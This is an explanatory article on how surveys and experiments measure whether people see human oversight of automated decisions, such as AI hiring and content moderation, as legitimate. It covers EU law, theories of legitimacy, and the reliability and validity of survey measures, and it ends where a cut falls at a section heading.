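# How researchers measure whether people see human oversight of automated decisions as legitimate

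## What is measured, and why

Many laws and company policies reflect the assumption that people find an automated decision, such as the rejection of a job application, more acceptable when a human reviews it. Researchers test this assumption with surveys and experiments. They measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision, or the authority behind it, is proper and deserves acceptance. A survey cannot settle whether the authority actually has the right to decide, which is called normative legitimacy.

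Automated decision-making is the use of software, from simple rules to machine learning, to make or largely determine decisions about people. Banks use it for loans, social media platforms for disputed posts and public agencies for benefits. Its use in hiring has spread quickly. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of American human resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for this work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. It also cites a survey in which 88% of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany agreed that screening loses qualified candidates whose résumés do not match the job description exactly. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a United States federal age-discrimination claim over the automatic rejection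 of applicants.

### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight covers any arrangement that lets a person check, change, stop or review an automated system's decisions. These arrangements would do very different things for a rejected applicant.

If hiring software only gives advice, such as a score or a recommendation, a recruiter decides on every application and can still accept one that the software rated poorly. If the software instead screens the applications, the recruiter decides only among those that pass, and nobody reads the rest. An employer could truthfully say of both arrangements that a human makes the final choice, even though under screening the software alone rejects some applicants.

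A third possibility is supervision, in which the software decides each case while a person monitors the decisions and can override one or halt the system. Alternatively, a person may review an application only when a rejected applicant appeals. The experiment by Wang and colleagues also included an opt-out, which lets applicants ask for a human evaluation from the start. An opt-out takes the case away from the software, so it is more an alternative to automated decision-making than a way of overseeing it.

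The usual labels for human oversight describe how closely a person is involved in each decision. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) explains that a human is "in the loop" when involved in every decision and "on the loop" when monitoring the system's overall operation. Laux also distinguishes oversight by whether the person's involvement could have changed the system's initial output. Oversight is first-degree if it could, and second-degree if the person can only correct the output afterwards, through a review, an audit or an appeal. At Meta, for example, a content moderator who decides whether a post stays up is a first-degree overseer. The company's Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree one. In 2022 it restored a post that a partly automated system had removed. Supervising a system is first-degree oversight if the supervisor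 can stop a rejection before it goes out, but second-degree if they only read the logs a week later.

Appeals also differ from the other arrangements because they do not change decision authority, meaning who makes the final decision in the ordinary case. An employer can let software decide alone and offer an appeal, or have a recruiter decide and offer none. If a study mentions only "human involvement", participants have to guess which of these they are judging.

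### What the question is about

A rejected job applicant who calls the result illegitimate may mean that this decision was wrong. She may instead mean that no employer should hire people using an automated system with human oversight. Or she may doubt that the overseer, whether a recruiter or a panel, is entitled to make the final decision.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, put questions of all these kinds to American Facebook users, who judged decisions to remove disputed posts or leave them up. The process was a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants said whether they were satisfied with how the process had handled the decision, whether Facebook should keep using the process, and whether it "should be the authority making moderation decisions". The last question comes close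 to asking whether a body has the right to decide, although none of the human bodies was overseeing an algorithm. Pan and colleagues added these answers to two others, on trust and fairness, to get a single legitimacy score. The total makes processes easier to compare but doesn't show what a respondent objected to.

The distinction matters in practice because people's views of a decision depend heavily on whether they like the result. In the same experiment, agreement with the outcome affected the legitimacy score more than the choice of process did. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021), by researchers in Germany, measured the legitimacy of a vaccination plan separately from the fairness of the process that produced it. Martin and Waldman, who study companies, distinguish the legitimacy of a decision from that of the firm behind it.

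Most studies measure people's views of the decision, or of the system together with its overseer. They seldom measure views of the overseer's own authority, and a high rating for a system "with human review" does not show that respondents see that authority as legitimate. Respondents may welcome a recruiter as a check on the software without thinking that recruiters have any special right to decide.

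It also matters whether a study asks decision subjects, the people whom decisions are about, or observers, who judge decisions about others. Wang and colleagues recruited job seekers and asked which system they would prefer to be judged by, so participants had to imagine themselves as decision subjects. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose observers, reasoning that an institution's legitimacy rests on the attitudes of the wider public and that most users never take part in a dispute over a removed post.

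### Why lawmakers and deployers want to know

Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, have an interest in whether people see its human oversight as legitimate. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. If adding a human reviewer brought some of those applicants back, the benefit might justify the reviewer's salary. Public institutions have a further reason to care. Pan and colleagues review evidence that people who see an institution as legitimate accept its unpopular decisions more readily. Their example is *Bush v. Gore*, the United States Supreme Court ruling that decided the contested 2000 presidential election. Compliance was swift, and the court's standing did not measurably fall.

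European lawmakers have gone further and made public trust an aim of regulation. Laux reads the AI Act as treating trust as an end in itself, since people who trust a technology are more likely to use it and so realise its supposed economic benefits. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Laux, lists reasons why a human presence might produce that trust. People may expect the human to catch errors, consider their circumstances, explain the result, listen to an objection or answer for a mistake. Two respondents who both favour "human oversight" may therefore expect quite different things from it. Langer, Baum and Laux also warn that a human who contributes nothing can still raise trust.

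### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include certain recruitment tools. The text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require a recruiter to read every application or give rejected applicants a right to a review. It requires human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

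These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

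Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention.

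Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Laux gives the example of a university that uses software to recommend applicants but leaves admission to an employee, which would fall outside the article. Critics fear that an employee who rubber-stamps the recommendations could also be enough to take the decision outside it, so European data protection authorities have insisted that oversight be more than token. The Commission proposed amending the article in a separate package on data law, but EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise draft in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the amendment. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement on the package in the first half of 2027.

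Article 14 calls for someone who can supervise a system, and Article 22 for someone who can step in on behalf of a particular person. An experiment showing that applicants welcome a recruiter who decides every case does not directly show how people view either arrangement.

### How the experiments work

The simplest experiment would give a control group a story about software rejecting a job application, and a treatment group the same story with a human reviewer added. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance in age, politics or dislike of computers. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the reviewer.

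Many studies compare several treatments instead of using a plain control. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) described decision-making in the European Union to participants as human, automated or a hybrid of the two. To check whether they had noticed the difference, it asked them to rate how technically automated the process was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 2.11 for the human version, 4.16 for the hybrid and 4.52 for the automated one. Participants told the versions apart, but they saw the hybrid as nearly as automated as the version without humans. If two versions that seem this similar receive similar legitimacy ratings, people may not care whether a human is involved, or they may not have noticed much human involvement in the hybrid.

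Stories of this kind are called vignettes, and a vignette experiment varies their details at random. In the German vaccination study, participants read that either an automated system or the country's standing commission on vaccination had drawn up the plan, and that either teachers or prisoners would get priority. Crossing the two details lets researchers separate the effect of who decided from the effect of who benefited. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, varied the type of public decision, the procedures governing it, the data used and the errors produced. Each participant may also judge several versions. In the study by Pan and colleagues, all 93 participants with usable data saw all four moderation processes in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across the processes.

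In a conjoint experiment, participants weigh many features at once. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems, each described by six attributes whose levels varied at random. Participants had to pick one system from each pair. In one pair, the first system let AI decide alone and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants, while the second had a human decide on the AI's suggestions and wrongly rejected about 30%. From thousands of such choices, researchers can calculate the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute level replaces another. Replacing "AI decides alone" with "AI suggests, human decides" raised that probability by 28.7 percentage points. Because an AMCE combines how many people lean each way with how strongly they do so, this figure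 can't be read as the share of applicants who prefer a human.

With so many attributes and possible comparisons, a researcher who searches long enough will find a striking difference by chance. Preregistration guards against this. Wang and colleagues publicly posted their hypotheses, rules for excluding participants and statistical models on 17 June 2026, before they examined the data, so readers can tell the planned tests from the exploratory ones.

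Even a planned test yields an estimate that would vary somewhat from sample to sample. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Wang and colleagues estimated that an appeal added 2.5 percentage points more to a system's chance of being chosen when a human was already involved than when AI decided alone. The interval ran from 0.4 to 4.7 points, so the true difference could be close to zero, and it was not statistically significant under a different statistical model. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect, but researchers can conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if the interval is also narrow enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

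## Theories of legitimacy and what they predict

Research on perceived legitimacy goes back largely to the German sociologist Max Weber, who asked why people obey rulers and officials when nobody forces them to. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) argued that habit, personal advantage and loyalty all play a part but are too unreliable, even together, to support a system of authority. He added that people normally also believe the authority is legitimate, and that every such system tries to encourage this belief.

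Weber left open whether the belief is correct. He describes perceived legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls descriptive. Some philosophers tie normative legitimacy to the justification of coercive power or to a right to rule. A government can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. Levi, Sacks and Tyler use the word "legitimacy" for the beliefs that support willing obedience, and they note that governments have often called on that obedience to carry out morally dubious policies. Job applicants might likewise accept software because they do not know it discriminates against them. This is one reason some philosophers object to treating public acceptance as a justification.

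Weber also distinguished three types of authority, based on tradition, a leader's exceptional personal qualities, and legal rules. Under legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office because the rules give that office its powers. If people think about automated decisions this way, adding a human will do little for legitimacy unless they believe the rules entitle that person to decide, as they entitle a judge to set bail.

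### Approval and obligation

Later researchers turned Weber's idea into two different definitions. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) covers organisations in general, including companies that nobody has a duty to obey. It defines legitimacy, as quoted by Waldman and Martin, as a generalised perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a "socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". By this definition, an employer's hiring system is legitimate if people think using it is an acceptable way for an employer to behave.

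The psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied why people obey the law, set a stricter test. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006), he describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is appropriate, proper and just, so that they feel they ought to defer to its decisions. This sense of obligation matters because it is supposed to change behaviour. Levi and colleagues call the obligation "value-based legitimacy" and the resulting compliance "behavioral legitimacy".

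Tyler's definition fits a tax office better than an employer. Someone who receives a tax bill may pay it because she thinks she should or because she fears a fine. A rejected job applicant has no comparable order to obey. She can complain, sue or tell her friends not to apply, but if she does none of these, it may only mean that she has moved on. Suchman's definition is easier to apply to her case, though it is less demanding. She could consider the employer's review procedure proper and still feel no obligation to accept the result.

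Suchman also distinguished three sources of legitimacy. Legitimacy is pragmatic if people approve out of self-interest, moral if they think the organisation is doing the right thing, and cognitive if the arrangement seems so obvious that they take it for granted. An applicant may like human review because a reviewer could rescue her application (pragmatic), because she thinks it wrong for a machine to judge people (moral), or simply because recruiters have always read applications (cognitive). Cognitive legitimacy could fade as automated hiring becomes familiar, so the same experiment might produce different results ten years later.

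Suchman's definition refers to a perception shared across a society, whereas a survey collects individual opinions. Thaler and colleagues (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, report that organisation researchers are increasingly interested in these individual judgements. Averaging those judgements does not quite recover the shared perception. For example, someone may dislike AI hiring but keep quiet because they believe everybody else accepts it.

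### How legitimacy differs from trust, fairness and satisfaction

Researchers often measure trust or fairness and draw conclusions about legitimacy, but Waldman and Martin treat these as separate concepts. In the research they review, people judge someone's trustworthiness by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. A taxpayer may trust her accountant more than the tax office on all three, but she does not think her accountant has the right to set her tax bill. She may also doubt a judge's competence and still accept that the judge has the right to make the final decision.

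Measures of fairness cover how results are distributed, the procedure used and how people are treated during it. Fair procedure is better understood as a possible cause of legitimacy than as the same thing. For example, a parole board that drew names from a hat would give every prisoner the same chance, but many people would think this an improper way to decide who leaves prison because it ignores everything the decision ought to depend on.

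Satisfaction with a result differs from belief that the system is legitimate. Someone who receives a benefit by mistake may be delighted with a system that she would call indefensible if asked. In Tyler's research, fair procedures made people willing to comply even when they came out worse off. Waldman and Martin note that more recent studies of American courts challenge the idea that process matters more than outcome, since people who disagree with a ruling tend to see the court as less legitimate. If that holds for automated decisions, a human reviewer could raise perceived legitimacy merely because participants expect the human to give them the answer they want. Researchers can check for this in an experiment by varying the result and telling every participant what it was.

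### Control over the result

If procedure affects legitimacy, a theory has to explain why people care about procedure. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) review three explanations, which they call the instrumental, relational and moral virtues models.

The instrumental account holds that people value a procedure for its effect on the outcome. It comes from the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, who studied how people want third parties to settle their disputes. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) separates control over the decision from control over the process, such as choosing and presenting evidence. People in a dispute will often let a judge decide, but they want to keep control of the evidence because it helps them get the result they think they deserve.

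If applicants care only about the result, they should value a human reviewer in proportion to how many wrong rejections the reviewer corrects. Suppose that software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and a reviewer catches half of those mistakes. The reviewer then saves 5 out of every 100 qualified applicants. If the software wrongly rejects 30%, the same reviewer saves 15, so applicants should value the reviewer three times as much. If the reviewer never changes a decision, applicants should not value the reviewer at all, however bad the software is.

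The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of mistakes at both error rates, and that applicants believe this. But applicants might think that a company with bad software probably has bad reviewers too. A flat result could then come from purely instrumental applicants who doubt that the review works. Researchers can rule this out by telling applicants how many mistakes the reviewer corrects, rather than only that review is "available".

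Wang and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld, which found that fair procedure matters most to people who receive bad results. This finding does not confirm the instrumental account, because the research compares people who did well with people who did badly, rather than accurate systems with inaccurate ones. A rejected applicant may care about procedure even if the software hardly ever makes a mistake.

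### A sign of respect

Allan Lind and Tyler developed the relational account in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people use procedures to judge their own standing. A person learns whether she is regarded as a full member of the community from whether an official listens and takes her case seriously or brushes her aside. People care about this even when the result would be the same either way.

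A 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, helps to distinguish the two accounts. Students worked on a task towards a target that the experimenter set. Some could give their views before the target was set, others only after it was final, and the rest not at all. The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, as the instrumental account predicts. But those who spoke too late to change anything still judged it fairer than those who had no say, which is hard to explain with the instrumental account.

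A defender of the instrumental account could reply that the students hoped to change the decision, or to have more influence next time. The result also fits a mixture of motives, since speaking in time to affect the decision helped more than speaking too late. Later work has mostly assumed such a mixture. Barry and Shapiro's *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) takes as established that voice, the chance to state one's case, makes a procedure seem fairer for both instrumental and non-instrumental reasons, and examines when each applies. In its two laboratory studies, people's motivation to speak up depended partly on the characteristics of the authority hearing the complaint.

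In the two studies in *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), researchers asked people to appraise themselves as part of the evaluation of a written assignment, and randomly varied how much influence they promised participants. Participants who appreciated having a voice tended to see more justice in the process. This correlation is weaker evidence than the 1990 experiment provides, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to appreciate having a voice. Someone who already thinks well of the process may appreciate the voice for that reason.

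All these studies concern a person's chance to speak, which many forms of human oversight do not offer. A supervisor who watches a dashboard never hears from the applicants. On the relational account, such a supervisor has some value only if applicants take the mere presence of a human as a sign that the organisation takes them seriously. The account predicts more strongly that a reviewer who reads an applicant's objection and replies to it should help, even if the decision stands. But if the applicant finds out that the reviewer was never allowed to change anything, she may take the whole exercise as an insult.

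The relational account also gives no reason to expect the benefit of a human to grow with the error rate, because being heard matters whether or not the software is accurate. Wang and colleagues based their hiring experiment on this difference.

Some preferences for control or human involvement are hard to classify under either of the two accounts. Wang and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to noticeably improve the forecasts. The participants seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount, and there was no official whose respect they could have been seeking.

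According to the moral virtues model, people care about justice because it is right. This model may best explain what observers think. An observer who will never apply for parole has no result to control and no standing to protect, unless she imagines herself in the prisoner's place. She can still believe that a machine should not decide whether someone stays in prison, and a lower error rate may not change her mind.

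### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union use a different framework. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and a government's responsiveness to what they want, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process in between, including whether it is accountable, transparent and open to the people it affects.

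A human overseer could contribute at any of these points. A reviewer can improve the output by catching wrongful benefit refusals, and the throughput by being able to explain a refusal and answer for it. The overseer would have to bring in the people who live under the decisions to improve the input, as an elected councillor or a panel of benefit claimants might. Ordinary civil servants and recruiters do not do this.

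The framework is useful mainly because it distinguishes different aspects of human oversight, but these are harder to measure separately. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, the 2020 experiment that compared human, hybrid and automated decisions, tried to measure input, process and output legitimacy. According to Waldman and Martin, it measured input legitimacy by asking whether the right people, including people like the respondent, had taken part. For output legitimacy, it asked whether the decision would achieve various goals and whether the respondent agreed with it. Its questions about the process covered appropriateness, fairness and satisfaction, without defining any of them. Respondents who liked the decision could easily have expressed that in their answers about the process, so the measures may overlap more than the concepts they are meant to capture.

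The framework also fits governments better than companies, because citizens have a claim to take part in decisions about public spending, while job applicants usually have no such claim in a company's hiring. If a study found no benefit from a representative overseer in hiring, that would be weak evidence of whether one would help in a welfare office.

### Delegation to a machine

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, draw on principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. In this theory, a principal gives a task to an agent but cannot fully observe or control what the agent does. A government that hands work to an AI system has this problem, and so do the citizens the government acts for. Wuttke and colleagues argue that people will worry about whether anyone can assess how the system decides, whether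 they can contest its decisions, and whether the state could still manage without the system.

They expected a pattern they call "failure by success". AI makes a service faster and cheaper, so people welcome it and the government uses more of it. Staff then leave, expertise disappears and the remaining officials can no longer correct the system. On this account, human oversight is valuable as long as it keeps humans in control, and a person who stays in the role after losing that control contributes to the failure.

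To test the theory, Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three descriptions of government work, on tax returns, welfare applications and bail. Each description had five versions. One described human officials, including their delays and inconsistencies. The other four described an AI system and its benefits, such as faster refunds. Three of these added a paragraph about a danger, either that nobody could assess the system, that people could hardly contest its decisions, or that the state had come to depend on it.

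The paragraph about contestability in the tax version describes a powerless overseer. Human auditors officially had to sign every assessment, but after staff cuts they approved most of them without review. The AI also handled the first round of objections, and taxpayers had to go to court to get a human to look at their case. The welfare version was similar.

Trust in government averaged 3.21 on a seven-point scale after the human version and 3.71 after the version that mentioned only the benefits of AI, but participants also felt a greater loss of control after the benefits version, by 0.36 points. When participants read about the dangers of AI, trust was lower than after the human version, by 0.51 points for dependency, 0.45 for contestability and 0.55 for assessability. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 in all three.

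The most informative comparison for human oversight is between the two AI versions with the same opening text. Adding the contestability paragraph to the list of benefits lowered trust by nearly a full point. In a pre-test with 301 other people, agreement that they could effectively challenge an unfair state decision was 0.90 points lower among those who read the contestability version than among those who read the human version. Some of that gap may come from the AI itself, since the human version mentioned neither the AI nor the danger.

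This still does not isolate the effect of a powerless overseer, because the paragraph also mentions staff cuts and uncorrected errors, and the tax version ends by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Any of these could have lowered trust. No version gave the same AI system an overseer who did the job properly, so the experiment cannot show how much one would have helped. It also measured trust in government and a feeling of lost control, which the theory connects to legitimacy but which are not the same as legitimacy.

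In the welfare scenario, trust in the government was only 0.24 points lower after the dependency paragraph and 0.20 points lower after the contestability paragraph than after the human version, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. Trust had little room to fall because it was already low in the human version, which described officials taking four to six weeks to process a standard application. Average trust there was 2.97, the lowest of the three human versions.

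However, Waldman and Martin cite a 2019 paper by Ulrich Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, which suggests that people may see algorithmic decisions as more legitimate because they cannot question them. If so, putting a human in charge could reduce legitimacy by reminding people that somebody's judgement is involved and might be wrong.

### Predictions about a human overseer

An experiment can help to separate these theories by varying how often the system errs, what the overseer can do and who the overseer is. An overseer may be powerless because the rules do not allow them to change a decision, or because they never use the power they have. This difference should matter much only in Weber's account. A judge who signs whatever the software recommends still has the legal authority to decide, so people who care about legal authority may accept the signature, while people who want mistakes corrected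 would see no value in it.

Nearly all the theories predict that the overseer's position affects perceived legitimacy, but for different reasons. On the instrumental account, a senior title helps only because it suggests that the overseer is competent and can overturn decisions. On the relational account, respect means more when it comes from someone who speaks for the group, so a hearing before a judge should make oversight seem more legitimate than a call from an anonymous contractor would. On the delegation account, oversight should seem more legitimate when the overseer answers to the public and knows the work well enough to do it without the software.

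| Theory | Does the benefit grow with the error rate? | Does an overseer who cannot or does not change decisions help? | Does the overseer's office matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority (Weber) | No | Only if the rules entitle the overseer to decide | Yes, it is what people defer to |
| Instrumental (Thibaut and Walker) | Yes, if the overseer catches errors | No | Only as a sign of skill or power |
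| Relational (Lind and Tyler) | No | Yes, if people feel heard and do not see it as a sham | Yes, if the office speaks for the group |
| Input, throughput and output (Scharpf, Schmidt) | Yes, through output | A little, by explaining decisions | Yes, if it represents those affected |
| Delegation (Wuttke and colleagues) | Yes, but some benefit remains when errors are rare | No | Yes, if it is expert and answers to the public |

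Most of these predictions apply the theories to a case they were not developed to explain, so a failed prediction may be evidence against that application but not against the theory itself. Different theories can also be true of different people in the same sample. If half the participants want errors corrected and the other half want to be heard, the average benefit of an overseer will grow with the error rate, but more slowly than the instrumental account predicts. Researchers with a small sample could easily miss that growth and might wrongly conclude that nobody was thinking about errors.

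## Turning legitimacy into survey questions

To test these predictions, researchers have to turn legitimacy into questions that a participant can answer in a few seconds. The wording matters because adding a human reviewer could make a decision seem fairer without making anyone feel more obliged to accept it.

### A single question

The shortest measure is a single statement that participants rate by how much they agree with it. After reading about a rejected job application, a participant might rate "This decision was legitimate" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Waldman and Martin used a slider for this rating.

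A question like this is quick and lets participants weigh whatever matters to them, but it leaves "legitimate" undefined. One person may take the word to mean lawful and another reasonable. Researchers can avoid this problem by basing the survey statement on a definition. For Suchman's definition, they could ask people whether they agree that "it is acceptable for an employer to decide this way". For Tyler's, they could use "the applicant should accept this decision even if she disagrees with it".

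Researchers who ask one question once also cannot separate real differences of opinion from noise. A participant who chooses 5 might have chosen 4 if she had been tired or had skimmed the story. A slider does not solve this, because a participant who answers 63 out of 100 instead of 5 out of 7 has not necessarily thought about her answer any more precisely.

Researchers can ask several questions and combine the answers, as Pan and colleagues did in their study of content moderation. Random errors in individual answers then tend to cancel out, and the questions can cover more aspects of legitimacy. It is difficult to decide which questions belong together.

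### The EU budget experiment

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, uses separate questions for input, throughput and output legitimacy. Starke and Lünich preregistered their hypotheses and ran their experiment in Germany in April 2019. They invited 3,000 members of a volunteer panel, and 612 finished the questionnaire. They removed 14 people who failed an attention check and 26 who answered too quickly, which left 572. Participants were unpaid, and about 59% had a tertiary education, so the sample does not represent the German public.

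Each participant read one of three short texts about how the EU might set its annual budget. In the politicians-only version, which describes the existing procedure, the European Commission drafts the budget, and the Council and the European Parliament debate it, negotiate and change it if necessary. In the hybrid version, an AI system calculates the draft, and the EU institutions debate and change it in the same way. In the AI version, the system calculates the budget, the European Court of Auditors checks it, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it. All three texts included the same pie chart of spending, so participants judged different procedures that led to the same result.

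Starke and Lünich treat the AI version as a decision by AI alone, even though it includes an audit and two signatures. Participants seem to have noticed these. They rated the role of politicians or political institutions on a five-point scale, with averages of 4.45 for the politicians' version, 3.41 for the hybrid and 2.63 for the AI version. This partly addresses the concern that people overlooked the humans in the hybrid, which they had rated as nearly as automated as the AI version. But the ratings also mean that the experiment does not compare a human overseer with none. The difference between the hybrid and the AI version is closer to the effect of replacing a signature with a debate that can change the budget.

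Participants then rated statements from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree), or could answer "don't know". The three statements on input legitimacy were "All citizens had the opportunity to participate in the decision-making process", "People like me could voice their opinions in the decision-making process" and "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput legitimacy, participants said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate.

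Starke and Lünich measured output legitimacy in two parts. Participants judged whether the process could achieve four goals, such as better environmental protection and a more competitive European economy. They also rated their approval of the decision itself, using the statements "I accept the decision", "I agree with the decision" and "The decision satisfies me".

The table gives the differences between the versions, roughly in points on the five-point scale.

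| Measure | Hybrid compared with politicians | AI compared with politicians | Hybrid compared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.26 | −0.49 | +0.23 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 | +0.28 |
| Output: achieving goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Output: approval of the decision | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 | +0.37 |

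The hybrid scored significantly higher than the AI version on everything except achieving goals, but it did no better than the politicians on any measure. Starke and Lünich had expected participants to credit the AI with better analysis, and so to rate both the hybrid and the AI version above the politicians on output.

The hybrid scored lower on input legitimacy even though Parliament and the Council can change the budget just as they can in the existing procedure, so citizens have formally lost nothing. Participants may have suspected that politicians would be reluctant to change a budget that a computer had calculated to be optimal. Or they may have disliked the arrangement and rated it lower on every question where they could. The experiment may also understate the loss, because input scores were already low, at 1.90 for the politicians' version on a scale that starts at 1, and someone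 who gives the politicians the lowest possible rating cannot rate the AI lower.

Starke and Lünich conclude that people saw the hybrid as no less legitimate than the politicians' existing procedure, in both its process and its results. Their data are compatible with this but do not establish it. For the legitimacy of the process (throughput), the figures they report imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −0.26 to 0.12. The hybrid could therefore have scored below the existing procedure by almost as much as it scored above the AI version.

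### Reliability

Random error in people's answers makes real effects look smaller. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from this error.

Suppose that a human reviewer really raises perceived legitimacy by 0.50 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread around the average, and its square is the variance.) Suppose also that the questions have a reliability of 0.64. Random errors push some answers up and others down, so they leave the average of each group where it was, but they spread the answers out. If people's true views have a variance of 1, their recorded answers have a variance of 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, and a standard deviation of 1.25. The gap of 0.50 between the groups is then only 0.50 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40 of the standard deviation that researchers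 see. The general formula is:

expected observed effect = true effect × √reliability = 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40

This makes the effect easier to miss. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, and about 100 per group for an effect of 0.40. A team that recruited 64 per group without allowing for the noise would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the reviewer's effect, and might report that human oversight made no difference.

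Asking more questions makes the measure more reliable. If researchers average three questions that each have a reliability of 0.64, and the errors in them are unrelated, the reliability of the average is (3 × 0.64) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.64), or about 0.84. The expected observed effect then rises to 0.46.

Researchers can't observe people's true views, so they have to estimate how reliable their measures are. They usually use Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of questions and with how closely the answers correlate. Starke and Lünich used it to check their measures. But participants who tick 4 for every question without reading inflate alpha, and so do questions that repeat each other in different words.

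A high alpha also does not rule out an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If all the participants imagine that the "human reviewer" is a senior specialist, but the company uses temporary staff, the company may learn little about its own system from their answers, even if those answers are perfectly consistent.

### Whether the questions measure legitimacy

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but wrong. A set of survey questions can likewise be reliable but lack construct validity, which means it does not capture the concept it is meant to capture.

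Researchers can use factor analysis to check whether survey questions measure the same attitude. They look for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and estimate how strongly each question is related to a shared underlying attitude, called a factor. If people who call a process fair also tend to call it appropriate, but these answers are only weakly related to whether they think citizens had any influence, the questions probably reflect two attitudes. Researchers can also calculate how much of the variation in the answers the factor accounts for on average, as Starke and Lünich did.

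Researchers may drop survey questions that do not fit their statistical model. Starke and Lünich planned to measure throughput legitimacy with six adjectives (fair, satisfactory, just, appropriate, reliable and trustworthy). They kept only "fair", "satisfactory" and "appropriate", and disclosed that they did so because the shorter list fitted their model better. People may well think that a machine is more reliable than a politician, or less trustworthy, but the final measure no longer covers reliability or trustworthiness. Selecting questions using the same data that later test the hypotheses can also make the fit look better than it would in a new sample.

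The measures of process and outcome may also overlap, since participants had to say both whether the process was "satisfactory" and whether the decision "satisfies me". The AI version scored 0.346 points below the politicians on throughput, the process measure, and 0.347 points below them on approval of the decision. The gaps could be nearly equal by coincidence, or because people who dislike a procedure also dislike its results. Both sets of questions might also have mostly measured whether people liked the idea of an AI setting the budget.

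Varying the budget as well as the procedure would help to tell these explanations apart. If changing the budget affected ratings of the process as much as ratings of the decision, researchers would have little reason to report them as two kinds of legitimacy. Starke and Lünich held the budget constant, which was sensible for comparing procedures but makes this check impossible.

Factor analysis also cannot establish what a factor should be called. Three questions may share a factor because they all measure legitimacy, or because they all measure a general fondness for technology. To find out which, researchers need evidence from outside the scale. They can interview participants about how they understood each question, or test whether the scores predict the effects legitimacy should have in theory, such as willingness to accept an unwelcome decision.

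### Comparing groups

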